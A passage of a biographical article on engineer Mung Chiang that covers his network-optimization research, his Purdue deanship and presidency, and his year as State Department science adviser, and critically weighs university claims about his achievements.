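# Mung Chiang: Network Researcher, State Department Adviser and University President

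## Stanford, Princeton and the mathematics of sharing a network

Mung Chiang (born in Tianjin, China, in 1977) is a Chinese American electrical engineer and university administrator who has been president of Northwestern University since 1 July 2026. He earned a bachelor's degree at Stanford in 1999, a master's in 2000 and a doctorate in 2003. He then joined the faculty of Princeton, where he won tenure in 2008, became a full professor in 2011 and took the Arthur LeGrand Doty chair in electrical engineering in 2013. In July 2017 he moved to Purdue University, in Indiana, as dean of engineering. He was on leave from December 2019 to December 2020 as science and technology adviser to the US Secretary of State. He became Purdue's executive vice president for strategic initiatives in April 2021 and was its president from January 2023 to June 2026.

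Sources differ on two of those dates. Purdue University's page about his inauguration gives 2004 as the year he started at Princeton, while Northwestern University's *Mung Chiang named next president of Northwestern* gives him 14 years there before Purdue, which would put the start in 2003. The inauguration page also dates the end of his deanship to 2023, but Purdue's longer biography, *Mung Chiang*, dates it to June 2022. The earlier date looks right for the deanship, since Mark Lundstrom followed him as acting dean while Chiang was still waiting to become president.

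Chiang's family moved to Hong Kong when he was 11, and he entered Stanford from a Hong Kong school in 1995. He majored in electrical engineering and mathematics and won a graduate fellowship from the Hertz Foundation in 1999. He completed his doctorate at Stanford in 2003, according to Stanford Engineering's *Mung Chiang, Engineering alumnus, wins NSF’s Waterman Award*. His advisers were Stephen Boyd, a specialist in convex optimization, and Thomas Cover, an information theorist. His thesis was titled *Solving nonlinear problems in communication systems using geometric programming and dualities*. An optimization problem is convex when, roughly, its landscape has a single hill, so a climber who keeps going up cannot get stuck on a lesser peak. Many problems in wireless design are not convex as engineers first write them, because each transmitter's signal interferes with its neighbors' signals.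 Geometric programming handles problems built from sums of products of powers of positive variables. Many limits on interference have this form, and such problems become convex when they are rewritten in the logarithms of those variables.

### Prices for a crowded link

At Princeton Chiang worked on a more general question: how should a network divide its capacity among its users, when no single machine in it can see every user and every link? Chiang (2005), in *Network Utility Maximization*, a lecture from his course on the optimization of communication systems, gives the standard treatment. Each sender $s$ transmits at a rate $x_s$ along a fixed path, and a utility function $U_s(x_s)$ measures how much the sender benefits from that rate. More is always better, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. Each link $l$ has a capacity $c_l$. Network utility maximization means choosing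 all the rates so that the total benefit is as large as possible and no link carries more than it can:

$$\text{maximize } \sum_s U_s(x_s) \quad \text{subject to } \sum_{s \text{ using } l} x_s \le c_l \ \text{ for every link } l$$

A central computer that knew every utility function could solve this directly. The internet has no such computer, so the problem has to come apart into pieces that senders and links can solve alone. The way to do that is to replace each hard capacity limit with a charge. Give every link a price $\lambda_l \ge 0$ and form the Lagrangian, which adds to the total benefit a term for each link's spare capacity:

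$$L(x,\lambda) = \sum_s U_s(x_s) + \sum_l \lambda_l \Big( c_l - \sum_{s \text{ using } l} x_s \Big)$$

Now collect the terms that belong to each sender. If $q_s$ stands for the sum of the link prices along sender $s$'s path, the same expression becomes

$$L(x,\lambda) = \sum_s \big[ U_s(x_s) - q_s x_s \big] + \sum_l \lambda_l c_l$$

and no bracket contains more than one sender's rate. This regrouping is the heart of dual decomposition. Each sender maximizes its own bracket, which means raising its rate until one more unit would bring a benefit of exactly $q_s$. It needs to know the total price on its path and nothing about anybody else. Each link, for its part, looks only at its own traffic $y_l$ and adjusts its price by a step of size $\alpha$:

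$$\lambda_l(t+1) = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_l(t) + \alpha\,(y_l(t) - c_l)\big)$$

A link's price rises when the link is overloaded and falls, to zero if necessary, when it has spare capacity. Because the utilities are concave and the capacity limits are linear, some set of prices makes these selfish choices together solve the original problem exactly. With suitable step sizes, the updates converge to that solution.

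In a small example, two links in a row each have capacity 1. One long flow crosses both links, and each link also carries one short flow. All three flows have logarithmic utilities, $U(x) = \log x$, so the benefit of one more unit is $1/x$ and a sender that faces a total price $q$ picks the rate $1/q$. By symmetry, the two links end with the same price $\lambda$. The long flow faces a total price of $2\lambda$ and sends at rate $1/(2\lambda)$, while each short flow faces a price of $\lambda$ and sends at rate $1/\lambda$. The long flow and one short flow must fill each link, so $1/(2\lambda) + 1/\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 1.5$. The long flow therefore gets a rate of 1/3 and each short flow gets 2/3.

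Nobody has to solve that equation, though. If both prices start at 1 and the step size is 0.5, the two rules get there by themselves:

| | Price of each link | Long flow | Each short flow | Load on each link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| After 1 update | 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| After 2 updates | 1.35 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 1.11 |
| After 3 updates | 1.41 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
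| Limit | 1.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

At the start, each link carries 0.5 more than its capacity, so its price rises by half of that. The later rows of the table follow the same rule. Close to the limit, each update removes about a third of the remaining error. The condition on step size is needed because, with a step of 4, the price would jump from 1 to 3, the load would drop to half the capacity, the price would fall back to 1, and the cycle would repeat forever.

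The long flow gets less because it uses capacity on every link it crosses. Tulane University's *Network Utility Optimization*, a set of lecture slides, solves the same layout for any number of links. With $L$ links the long flow's rate is $1/(L+1)$, so a flow across nine links would get a tenth of the capacity. Whether that is fair depends on the utility function. The two-link network would carry the most traffic, 2 units instead of 5/3, if the long flow got nothing, while an equal split would give every flow 1/2 and carry 1.5. Logarithmic utility gives a result between these two, called proportional fairness, which means that in a move to any other feasible allocation the percentage gains never add up to more than the percentage losses. Moving to the equal split, for instance, gives the long flow 50% more and takes 25% from each of the two short ones.

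### Layers as pieces of one problem

Chiang did not originate this framework, and he has said so in print. *Rate control in communication networks* (Kelly, Maulloo and Tan, 1998) analyzed two classes of algorithm that generalize the internet's method of raising rates a little at a time and cutting them by a fraction, and proved that both settle at a system optimum with proportional fairness. The 2005 lecture presents Frank Kelly's version alongside the one above. In Kelly's version, users decide how much to pay, and the network divides capacity according to the payments without needing anyone's utility function. *Stochastic Network Utility Maximization* (Yi and Chiang, 2008) is subtitled a tribute to Kelly's paper. Mathematicians had studied the underlying optimization problem since the 1960s, and Steven Low of Caltech published the price rule with a colleague in 1999, while Chiang was finishing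 his first degree.

Chiang and Low later wrote *Layering as Optimization Decomposition* (2007), a survey of more than 50 pages, with Robert Calderbank of Princeton and John Doyle of Caltech. It starts from the surprising fact that the existing internet already behaves much like the algorithm above. TCP, the protocol that governs sending rates, grew out of engineering rules of thumb. In the version called Reno, a sender increases the amount of data it keeps in flight by one packet per round trip, and halves that amount when a packet goes missing. Packet loss serves as the price, $q$. In the survey's model, a Reno sender with round-trip time $T$ settles at the sending rate $x$ where $1/T^2 = \tfrac{2}{3} q x^2$. Solving for $q$, treating it as the benefit of one more unit, and integrating gives a utility function of $-3/(2T^2x)$. Reno's designers had therefore unknowingly picked a utility function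 that favors senders with short round trips. Vegas and FAST, two versions of TCP that respond to delay instead of loss, have the logarithmic utilities of the worked example.

Other people, including Low, did most of that reverse-engineering. The 2007 paper added an argument about architecture. Engineers build networks in layers that separately handle the sending rate, the route, access to a shared radio channel and the transmission power, and each layer hides its workings from the one above. They drew the boundaries largely from experience. Chiang and his co-authors proposed writing a single utility maximization problem for the whole stack and treating every way of splitting the problem as a possible set of layers, with prices or similar quantities as the interfaces between them.

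Wireless power control shows why this separation is useful. On a radio network, the capacity of a link depends on the vector $w$ of everybody's transmission powers. When $c_l(w)$ replaces $c_l$, the Lagrangian still separates into two problems. The first is the same problem the senders faced before, and the second is to choose the powers that maximize $\sum_l \lambda_l c_l(w)$. The congestion prices that senders already respond to therefore also show where more power would help most, and the two layers need to exchange nothing else. Chiang had worked on this joint problem in a 2005 paper of his own.

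A problem can usually be split in more than one way, and the survey is most useful on this point. Chiang and colleagues list at least seven ways to split one family of problems, which includes power control in cellular networks and spectrum sharing on telephone lines. For example, a coordinator can allocate a quantity of the shared resource to each part of the network, or it can broadcast one common price and get a single number back from each part. The second method takes much less signalling. The seven versions also converge at different speeds in their numerical example. As evidence of use, they cited FAST TCP, a Caltech project that had set records for data transfer, and FAST Copper, a project at Princeton, Stanford and the Fraser Research Institute for which they reported only the goal of making broadband over telephone lines at least ten times faster.

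The authors discuss the method's limits at length. The main one is that it requires concave utility functions. A voice call is useless below a certain rate and hardly improves above it, so its utility function is shaped like a step, which is not concave. Suppose two such calls share a link of capacity 1, and each needs a rate of 0.6 and is worth 1 if it gets it. If the price per unit of rate is below about 1.67, both callers take 0.6 and the link overflows. If the price is higher, both give up. The best outcome is to admit one call, but a common price cannot select one caller over the other. In such cases the standard algorithm can produce rates that are worse than necessary or that exceed capacity. With two co-authors, Chiang derived conditions under which the algorithm still converges, provided that the operator sizes the links suitably. With Maryam Fazel, he found a way to compute the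 true optimum for many non-concave utility functions, but it requires a central computer, which the original method was meant to avoid.

Real protocols also fit the theory less neatly than Reno alone suggests. The mathematics assumes that all senders react to the same signal, but Reno senders watch for loss, while Vegas and FAST senders watch for delay. When the two kinds share links, the network may not maximize total utility and may have several resting points, although no user can gain without another losing. The basic model also treats traffic as a steady fluid from senders who never finish, while real transfers come and go. Near the end of the survey, the authors remark that "optimality is not the key point" and that they use optimization mostly as a language for comparing designs. That seems the right way to read the paper, because its claim about how to think through a network's structure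 holds even where the algorithm would miss the optimum.

### From equations to phone bills

In 2007 the Office of Naval Research awarded Chiang a Young Investigator grant of $300,000 over three years, one of 33 that year. Princeton University said the grant was for work on the mathematical foundations of communications networks. In 2009 Chiang founded the Princeton EDGE Lab to bring networking theory closer to practice. One of its projects applied the idea of a congestion price by charging people real money.

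Mobile carriers have to build enough capacity for the busiest hours of the day, and it sits idle for much of the rest. In *Pricing by timing*, Ha, Joe-Wong and colleagues argued that the pricing schemes then in use did not solve this, because a customer who pays by the gigabyte has no reason to wait for a quieter hour. They proposed varying the price by the hour. The patent application for the system, *System and Methods for Time Dependent Internet Pricing*, acknowledges that some carriers in India already did this for voice calls and that MTN in Africa tied call prices to congestion, but presents the idea as new for data.

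The system's name, TUBE, stands for time-dependent usage-based broadband price engineering. Chiang was the last of five authors on *TUBE* (Ha, Sen and colleagues, 2012), and the team built both the carrier's pricing software and an app for users' phones. The software computes prices that balance the cost of congestion at peak times against the cost of giving discounts at quiet ones, whereas the theory aims for the users' total benefit. The app displays the prices, and users can decide when to go online or leave the choice to an "autopilot". The team tried the system on 50 people with iPhones or iPads on a 3G network and billed them at the algorithm's prices. They report that demand became flatter over the day and that users could save money by choosing when and how much to use.

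A trial with fifty users is enough to show that the system runs and that people respond to it, but too small to show how it would affect peak traffic across a carrier's whole network. A later trial, the first with a commercial provider, is better evidence of that effect. Time-dependent prices lowered the ratio of peak to average traffic, whereas monthly data caps tended just to make people use less.

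How the app shows a price may matter as much as the price itself. *Electrical Engineering*, an article for Princeton's alumni magazine (Wolff, 2016), describes a smaller trial with 10 people in which the lab marked the cheapest periods green and the next cheapest yellow. The green discount was only 1 percent larger, but use rose significantly in the green periods. With so few participants, this result is at most suggestive. In the lab's surveys, more than half of respondents said they would wait three to five hours for a file download if it cost less.

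TUBE made part of the decision on the phone itself. Chiang's other practical interest, edge computing (also called fog computing), took this further by doing computation and storage on or near users' devices instead of in distant data centers. In 2015 Chiang, Helder Antunes and Tao Zhang met to plan an industry body that would promote common standards for edge computing. Their talks led to the OpenFog Consortium, which later became part of the Industrial Internet Consortium.

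Purdue University credits Chiang with three startups based on the lab's research, in mobile networks, artificial intelligence and the Internet of Things. DataMi, where he was founding chief executive, has the clearest link to the work above. It set out to sell the pricing algorithms, and its first product, DataWiz, tracked customers' data use and warned them before they went over their monthly cap. According to Purdue's biography, DataMi has served more than 60 million people. Purdue and Northwestern University say that he holds 26 US patents and that companies have licensed most of them. These figures come from his employers, and neither university names the licensees.

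The National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Chiang its Alan T. Waterman Award in 2013, with a million dollars for research over five years. The Hertz Foundation's *Hertz Fellow, Mung Chiang, Wins $1M NSF Waterman Award* (2013) reproduces the citation, which was for "fundamental contributions to the analysis, design and performance optimization of wireless networks". Subra Suresh, a former director of the NSF, told the alumni magazine that the work "links the worlds of theory and practice". The NSF describes the award as its highest honor, for researchers under 35. Northwestern's announcement makes the broader claim that it is the US government's highest honor for researchers under 40.

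Chiang also taught the subject to a much wider public through one of Princeton's first massive open online courses, which according to Purdue University has reached more than 400,000 people. He changed his campus teaching too, having students watch lectures before class and use class time for discussion. Princeton's engineering school gave him its teaching award in 2016. Purdue's *About President Mung Chiang* traces two books to the online courses: *Networked Life* (2012), an undergraduate text organized around 20 questions, and *The Power of Networks* (2016), which he wrote with Christopher Brinton for general readers.

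Chiang's honors for this research include a Guggenheim Fellowship in 2014 and the achievement award of INFOCOM, a leading networking conference, in 2022. The research also earned him the Founders Medal of the IEEE, the main professional society for electrical engineers, in 2025.

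## Engineering dean and adviser to the Secretary of State

When Chiang became dean in July 2017, the college was already large and well regarded. Purdue University's *Research leader tapped as Purdue dean for College of Engineering* (2017) reported that it had more than 8,700 undergraduates and 3,400 graduate students in fall 2016, and that its undergraduate, graduate and online programs were all in the national top ten. Purdue picked him from three finalists to succeed Leah Jamieson, who was stepping down after 11 years. Before he started, Chiang called the college's recent growth "remarkable", and Purdue's president, Mitch Daniels, cited recent major investments in it. So some of the growth Purdue later credited to Chiang had begun before he arrived.

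| | Around his arrival | Later in his deanship | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | about 12,100 | about 14,000 (2021) | Purdue |
| Rank, graduate engineering | 9th | 4th (2021 and 2022) | U.S. News & World Report |
| Rank, online engineering master's programs | top ten | 3rd of 112 (2022) | U.S. News & World Report |
| Rank, bachelor's degrees awarded | 6th (2018) | 2nd (2022) | American Society for Engineering Education |
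| Rank, doctorates awarded | 5th (2018) | 3rd (2022) | American Society for Engineering Education |
| Annual research awards | about $145 million | $221 million (2019) | Purdue |

The rankings are the best-supported part of this record. Hispanic Engineer's *Engineering programs in 2023 U.S. News Rankings* lists Purdue fourth, tied with Carnegie Mellon and behind MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. U.S. News surveyed 214 engineering schools and compared their research activity, faculty resources, entering students and reputation. Purdue had risen from seventh to fourth in March 2021, its first time in the top five since 1993–94 (Purdue University, 2021). The rise came three months after Chiang returned from a year in Washington, during which Mark Lundstrom was acting dean (Purdue University, 2019). Chiang himself said that any ranking is "partial, noisy, and never a reason for complacency" (Purdue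 University, 2022). Purdue University's *Purdue Engineering wins No. 4 national ranking* (2026) reports that the college is fourth again, nearly four years after Chiang gave up the deanship.

Purdue University's *College continues to lead the way in engineering education* cites the engineering education society's 2022 report, which lists 2,674 bachelor's degrees and 389 doctorates awarded by the college. A doctorate takes about five years, so many of the doctoral graduates had enrolled before Chiang arrived or soon after. The bachelor's figure is a fairer measure of his time as dean.

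The only figures for research funding come from Purdue itself. In December 2019 the university reported that annual research awards had risen 52% under Chiang to $221 million, which implies that they started at about $145 million. Its later biography of him gives a rise of over 70% in five years. From the same base that would be roughly $247 million, so most of the increase came in the first two and a half years. The growth in patent applications also came early, with a rise of 40% by 2019 and still "about 40%" at the end. Purdue also says that its online engineering program more than quadrupled in size, but does not give the initial number.

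### On loan to Washington

Purdue University's *Purdue engineering dean to spend year in U.S. Department of State* (2019), dated 9 December, announced that Daniels had approved a one-year leave of absence for Chiang. He served as science and technology adviser to the Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, from 16 December 2019 to 15 December 2020, and was the sixth person and first engineer to hold the post. His whole term fell within the first Trump administration, although at least one later news report places it under President Biden, who took office five weeks after Chiang left. Purdue lent him under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow people from universities and other institutions. He planned to return to Indiana every weekend.

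The Secretary of State's science and technology adviser reports to the under secretary for economic growth, energy and the environment rather than directly to the Secretary. In 2020 the under secretary was Keith Krach, a former chairman of Purdue's board of trustees. The fullest independent account of the office is *Inspection of the Office of the Science and Technology Adviser* (2021), by the State Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. The inspectors worked from January to April 2021, just after Chiang left, and refer to him by his post, not by name.

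Congress directed the department to create the position, and the office opened in 2000. It advises the department's leaders on subjects such as 5G mobile networks, artificial intelligence and quantum computing, represents the United States in several international science forums, and manages fellowships that place more than 50 scientists around the department. In January 2021 it had nine employees. The office has little authority over the fields it advises on. Another bureau formulates policy on scientific cooperation with other countries, the economic bureau handles 5G, and the White House science office leads on quantum research. Because Chiang was on loan, he could not formally supervise the career staff in his own office. He had to persuade other offices to act, and much of the inspectors' report concerns how well he did so.

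### 5G and the Clean Network

Tech diplomacy means treating technology, such as mobile networks and chips, as a subject of foreign policy. In 2020 the most pressing issue was 5G equipment. Huawei, a Chinese company, was a leading supplier, and US officials argued that the Chinese government could use its equipment to spy on other countries' networks or disrupt them. Huawei denied this. Carriers keep such equipment for many years, so the US government wanted to persuade other governments before their carriers signed contracts.

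Krach led the campaign, which the department called the Clean Network. It began with Pompeo's program to require a trusted route for all network traffic in and out of American diplomatic facilities, which Krach (2020) discussed in a May interview, *The Need for a 5G "Clean Path"*. In August the department extended the idea well beyond 5G. In *Under Secretary Keith Krach Describes the U.S. CLEAN NETWORK initiative*, Krach (2020) presented new parts covering telephone carriers, app stores, apps, cloud storage and undersea cables. He said the purpose was to protect citizens' privacy and companies' sensitive information from "authoritarian malign actors".

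How well the Clean Network worked is harder to establish. The Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy says that Krach's team "decisively defeated China, Inc.", but the institute is named after Krach, who led the campaign, so its assessment is not independent. Chiang's part in the campaign is also unclear. He was probably involved, since he had spent his career on wireless networks and worked for Krach, but the inspectors do not list the Clean Network among his office's achievements. Their only specific finding about his own work on 5G is a criticism.

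### What Chiang started

Purdue's biography says that Chiang "initiated the U.S. government's tech diplomacy programs" but does not name them. An admiring profile by Moorer (2022), in *At the Intersection of Technology and Foreign Policy*, credits him with three programs: roundtables with chief technology officers, regional technology offices abroad, and a department-wide working group on tech diplomacy.

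Chiang's office held five roundtables online in 2020, according to the State Department's Office of Inspector General. Senior department officials and industry executives discussed 5G, smart cities, electronic components and what companies wanted from government.

Each regional office is a single diplomat, called a regional technology officer, whom the department posts to an embassy or consulate. Chiang's office and the economic bureau proposed the posts, and in 2020 a board of senior officials approved up to 12. The first three, in Tokyo, São Paulo and Sydney, were due to start in 2021, after Chiang had left. *New Chief S&T Adviser at State Department Looks to Expand Cadre* (McKenzie, 2024) traces part of the rationale to a 2015 National Academies report. Chiang's office had not worked out how the new officers would differ from the environment, science and technology officers whom another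 bureau already had in 12 cities, and the inspectors warned of duplicated work.

Still, the Regional Technology Officer Program is the most durable result of his year as adviser. McKenzie found officers in six cities by the start of 2024, and the one in London had helped to coordinate the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Congress wrote the program into the U.S. Code in December 2022. The text, reproduced in FindLaw's *Establishment and expansion of Regional Technology Officer Program*, authorizes up to $25 million a year through 2027 and assigns the program to the State Department's cyberspace bureau.

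Moorer's third item has the weakest support. In December 2020, the month Chiang left, the same board of senior officials convened the Technology Diplomacy Working Group because the department had too many offices with overlapping responsibilities for technology. The board made Chiang's office one of two co-chairs, and the group began its review in 2021. Chiang may have argued for such a group, but the inspectors credit the board with creating it.

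They give Chiang more personal credit for a science and technology agreement with Taiwan, which Moorer leaves out. Officials in other bureaus told them that he had pushed it through in months, when such agreements normally take years. The dates fit this account. At a dialogue with Taiwan's representatives on 20 November 2020, the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT), which stands in for an embassy there, announced an intention to negotiate. The two sides signed 24 days later, on 14 December. The State Department's *AIT and TECRO Sign an Agreement on Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2020) names Chiang among the six American officials at the online ceremony, which took place the day before his term ended.

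Credit for the semiconductor work is more widely shared. Chiang's office pressed several foreign governments to encourage semiconductor investment in the United States, and the inspectors link that work to a Taiwanese company's announcement of a $12 billion investment. This was the Arizona plant of TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. A State Department statement at the time credited Krach's economic team and the Commerce Department. Chiang's office was part of that team, so both accounts can be true, but neither shows how much he did himself.

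Soon after he arrived, Chiang began to promote quantum research agreements with other countries and discussed signing them with foreign officials, without coordinating with the responsible bureau or White House office. The inspectors concluded that this "complicated U.S. efforts." He also joined interagency discussions about China and 5G, which caused confusion, and two bureaus had to spend time clarifying the department's position. His staff said that two of his priorities, semiconductor supply chains and research integrity at American universities, did not match the office's written strategy, which dated from 2018. His focus on semiconductors looks like good judgment given the chip shortage of the following two years, whatever its effect on the office's planning.

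The State Department OIG puts much of the blame on the institution. The adviser's office had no clear mandate and had gone through four advisers or acting advisers in four years. A clearer mandate might have prevented Chiang's missteps. After he left, his successors planned to return the 5G work to the economic bureau.

"Initiated" is therefore fair for the roundtables and partly fair for the technology officers, whom his office proposed jointly with another. It overstates his role in American tech diplomacy in general, since Krach ran the largest effort of that year and science officers abroad had been doing related work before Chiang arrived. Tech diplomacy also remained a priority under the next administration. In July 2021, Biden's Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, announced plans to build up the department's capacity for "cyber and tech diplomacy", according to *Secretary of State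 Tony Blinken Sets Out Vision for Global Technology Diplomacy* (Peterson, 2021).

### Back in Indiana

Back at Purdue, Chiang founded the Center for Tech Diplomacy in 2021 after noticing that foreign policy officials lacked training material on new technology and its effects on security and trade. The center aimed to provide training as well as engineering advice, and its first event, at that year's Concordia summit, was about the semiconductor supply chain. It later became the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy, named after Krach, who had also chaired Purdue's board and supervised Chiang in Washington. Because of these ties, the center's praise for the Clean Network cannot count as outside evidence, although Moorer calls the center independent.

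In April 2021 Daniels also made Chiang executive vice president for strategic initiatives, from 1 May, while he remained dean. Purdue University's *Daniels taps Chiang, Bertoline for strategic leadership roles* (2021) describes the task as preparing Purdue to lead projects that large new federal investments would fund, in fields including secure microelectronics. The timing was good because Congress was then working on subsidies for chip manufacturing, and new factories would need engineers. In 2022 Purdue started semiconductor degrees and certificates from undergraduate to master's level. Lundstrom, who had stood in for Chiang in 2020, became the main figure in this work. Purdue University's *Arvind Raman selected as the next dean of Purdue’s College of Engineering* names him as the university's chief semiconductor officer.

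The subsidies became law in August 2022 as the CHIPS and Science Act. Northwestern University says that Chiang "helped design and implement" it, but does not say which part he worked on, when or for whom. Neither of Purdue's two biographies of him mentions the Act, which is odd if he played a substantial part in it. He could plausibly have helped design it. He was working on chip supply chains at the State Department in 2020, when members of Congress introduced the first version of the bill, and he could have advised them then or later from Purdue. But he had left government 20 months before the Act passed.

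The word "implement" is harder to justify. The Commerce Department distributes the manufacturing subsidies, including an award to TSMC's Arizona subsidiary that its agency NIST put at up to $6.6 billion. Chiang's job at Purdue was to win federal investment for a university. Training chip engineers and attracting factories, such as the SK hynix plant during his presidency, help carry out the law's purpose, but many universities could say the same. Northwestern's claim may be true in some modest sense, but readers would need a named task or a colleague's account to rely on it.

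In 2024 the Secretary of Energy appointed Chiang to the first board of the Foundation for Energy Security and Innovation, a nonprofit that Congress created through the same CHIPS and Science Act to support the Energy Department's work. He later became its chair and still held that post when Northwestern announced his appointment in May 2026.

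## President of Purdue and the move to Northwestern

Purdue's trustees unanimously elected Chiang on 10 June 2022 and announced the result together with Mitch Daniels's retirement, so most professors learned of the vacancy and the appointment on the same day. But the board's chair, Michael Berghoff, said that Daniels had indicated a year earlier that he was preparing to leave, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Daniels: Chiang ‘ideally suited’ to serve as Purdue president*.

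Three Purdue chapters of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) complained that there had been no open search. *As Purdue president announces replacement, some faculty question “secretive” selection process* (Thorp, 2022) quotes Leigh Raymond, president of the West Lafayette chapter, as saying that a search normally has a publicly known committee that includes students and professors. The chapters based their complaint on a 1966 statement by the AAUP and two national bodies for universities and their boards, which calls for boards and faculty to search together. They said they did not object to Chiang himself. Alice Pawley, a past president of the West Lafayette chapter, said that Daniels, a former governor of Indiana, had appointed half of the trustees.

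The trustees argued that they had, in effect, been testing Chiang for years. Daniels said he had given possible successors bigger jobs so that they could prove themselves, which suggests that Chiang's promotion to executive vice president in 2021 was partly a test. Berghoff said the board had watched Chiang for five years across a broad range of duties, and that several other universities had offered him their presidencies. Purdue University (2022) also cited the engineering college's rankings and his work recruiting companies and building ties with federal agencies. A board probably learns more from five years of observation than from a round of interviews, but it learns nothing that way about people who never worked at Purdue, and the professors had no say in who was given the bigger jobs.

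In his first month as president, Chiang told Thorp (2023), in *Purdue President Mung Chiang on how he'll follow up the "Daniels Decade"*, to expect "full continuity" with Daniels's presidency, with one change, "from Harley Davidson to Häagen-Dazs". Daniels stayed on at Chiang's suggestion as chair of the Purdue Research Foundation, a separate nonprofit that handles much of the university's economic development.

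### Growth and frozen tuition

Northwestern University says that Purdue's sponsored research spending passed $1 billion during Chiang's presidency, but gives no starting figure. It also credits his presidency with Purdue's most selective entering class, highest graduation rate and best fundraising year, without giving numbers. Purdue was already growing when he took over, so these records alone don't show how much he contributed.

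When Chiang left, about 58,000 students were on Purdue's main campus, which the university now counts as including both West Lafayette and Indianapolis. Purdue University's *Trustees request wide input in search for next Purdue president* (2026) lists more than 57,000 students in the two cities and more than 106,000 in the whole system.

Purdue was short of housing before Chiang became president. By his own account, applications had risen about 75 percent in eight or nine years, and West Lafayette city councilors were complaining that admissions had outpaced the supply of homes. On his first day he set up a council on student housing and well-being, which also considered graduate pay. Graduate workers wanted their minimum stipend raised from $24,000 to about $31,000. Housing problems continued in July 2024, when just over 700 of the 7,442 returning students who had chosen university housing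 did not get the rooms they expected, according to Purdue University's *Statements*.

Chiang promised to keep Daniels's tuition freeze "for as long as possible". Purdue counted 11 frozen years up to 2022–23 and 14 by 2026, so three of them were Chiang's. In June 2026, his last month, the trustees approved a budget that freezes base tuition again. Because other prices rose, the freeze has steadily cut tuition in real terms. Stephanie Masta, a Purdue professor and former university senator, told The Daily Northwestern, Northwestern's student newspaper, that the freeze was "only one part of the deal", because fees, housing and dining all went up. She gave no amounts, so it is unclear how much of the saving students kept. Her objection is still fair, since students who live on campus pay for housing and dining as well as tuition and fees.

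Others the newspaper interviewed at Purdue had mixed views of Chiang. One student said he "was everywhere" at sporting events and made the university feel like a family. A doctoral student who had also been at Purdue under Daniels thought the biggest change was the growth in industry partnerships. A recent graduate complained of brown water, mold and cockroaches in the dormitories. Masta found it hard to get a straight answer from Chiang and called him "very risk averse", especially where the trustees might disapprove.

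His position may explain some of that caution. In May 2025 Purdue ended its diversity, equity and inclusion activities on the trustees' authority, citing federal and state measures. The Trump administration had been canceling grants, and Purdue lost a $34.9 million grant meant to help more than 13,000 low-income Indiana students go to college. The university also fell out with *The Exponent*, the independent newspaper that covers the campus, and in June 2025 publicly described it as "a private business organization".

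### Indianapolis and the chip plant

For decades Purdue and Indiana University shared Indiana University Purdue University Indianapolis, a campus in the state capital. In June 2024 Chiang and Indiana University's president, Pamela Whitten, marked the agreement to dissolve it, and the two universities separated that July. Purdue now runs its part as an extension of the main campus. Others worked on the plan too. In January 2023 Chiang named Indianapolis as one of two important projects that the foundation under Daniels was helping to run. Its results are still to come. In November 2026 the trustees' vice chair, Michael Klipsch, called it "our biggest bet right now".

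The other large project is a $3.87 billion plant in the Purdue Research Park, announced on 3 April 2024 by SK hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips. The plant will package high-bandwidth memory by stacking memory chips and joining them into a single unit that can feed data quickly to an AI processor. Purdue University's *SK hynix announces semiconductor advanced packaging investment in Purdue Research Park* describes it as the largest single economic development in Indiana's history. The US Commerce Department announced $458 million for the plant under the CHIPS and Science Act.

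It is safer to say that Chiang helped to secure this investment than that he "secured" it, as Northwestern does. He worked for it, and in 2022 he traveled with Indiana's governor to meet companies in Taiwan and South Korea. But Purdue University's *Purdue's semiconductor leader*, an interview with Mark Lundstrom, introduces Lundstrom as a key figure in recruiting SK hynix, and the state and federal governments were also heavily involved.

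Many of the plant's neighbors opposed it. The site needed rezoning from residential to industrial use, and the West Lafayette city council considered the request on 5 May 2025. WBAA's *West Lafayette city council hears pushback as they approve rezoning* (2025) reports more than five hours of public testimony, most of it against. The council approved the change by 6 votes to 3 early the next morning, according to InkFreeNews' *West Lafayette City Council Approves Zoning For Semiconductor Facility* (2025). Opponents say in an online petition, *Most residents don’t realize this*, that they fear hazardous gases and PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, close to homes. They also complain that neither the company nor the foundation has published a full list of what the plant will store or discharge. Lundstrom told critics, some of them his own colleagues, that if the city missed this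 chance, "we will never have this opportunity again".

The opponents filed two lawsuits over the location, and Ground News' *December trial set for challenge of SK hynix semiconductor site* reports that both are due for trial in December. Construction has meanwhile gone ahead, and SK hynix held its groundbreaking ceremony on 27 August 2026, eight weeks after Chiang left, with Daniels representing Purdue. Evertiq's *SK hynix breaks ground on $4 billion packaging facility in Indiana* (2026) puts the expected investment at over $4 billion. The company plans to open the cleanroom by October 2028 and start mass production in the second half of 2029.

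### The dispute over Chinese graduate applicants

On 19 March 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to Chiang. Five other universities received similar inquiries. *Letter to Dr. Mung Chiang (President of Purdue University)* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025) described student visas as a "Trojan horse" for Beijing. Moolenaar gave Purdue 13 days to report where its Chinese students had studied before, who paid for them and which laboratories they worked in. He also asked how many students from each country had applied, been admitted and enrolled, but did not ask Purdue to turn anyone away.

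Purdue University (2025) sent back 47 pages, including counts for individual degree programs. The provost, Patrick Wolfe, wrote the reply, which reporters later obtained through a public records request. Wolfe agreed with the committee that American campuses were "soft targets for espionage and intellectual property theft", according to WBAA's *Congressional report cites Purdue in push for tighter limits on Chinese students*. He reported 2,183 Chinese students on the main campus, or 3.8 percent of the total, including 1,400 graduate students. Moolenaar had cited a study in which only a quarter of Chinese graduate students intended to settle in the West. Purdue answered that 97 percent of its 2023 Chinese graduates who reported their plans had stayed in the United States. The two figures can both be right, because Purdue's covers only the first step after graduation for the 296 people who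 replied.

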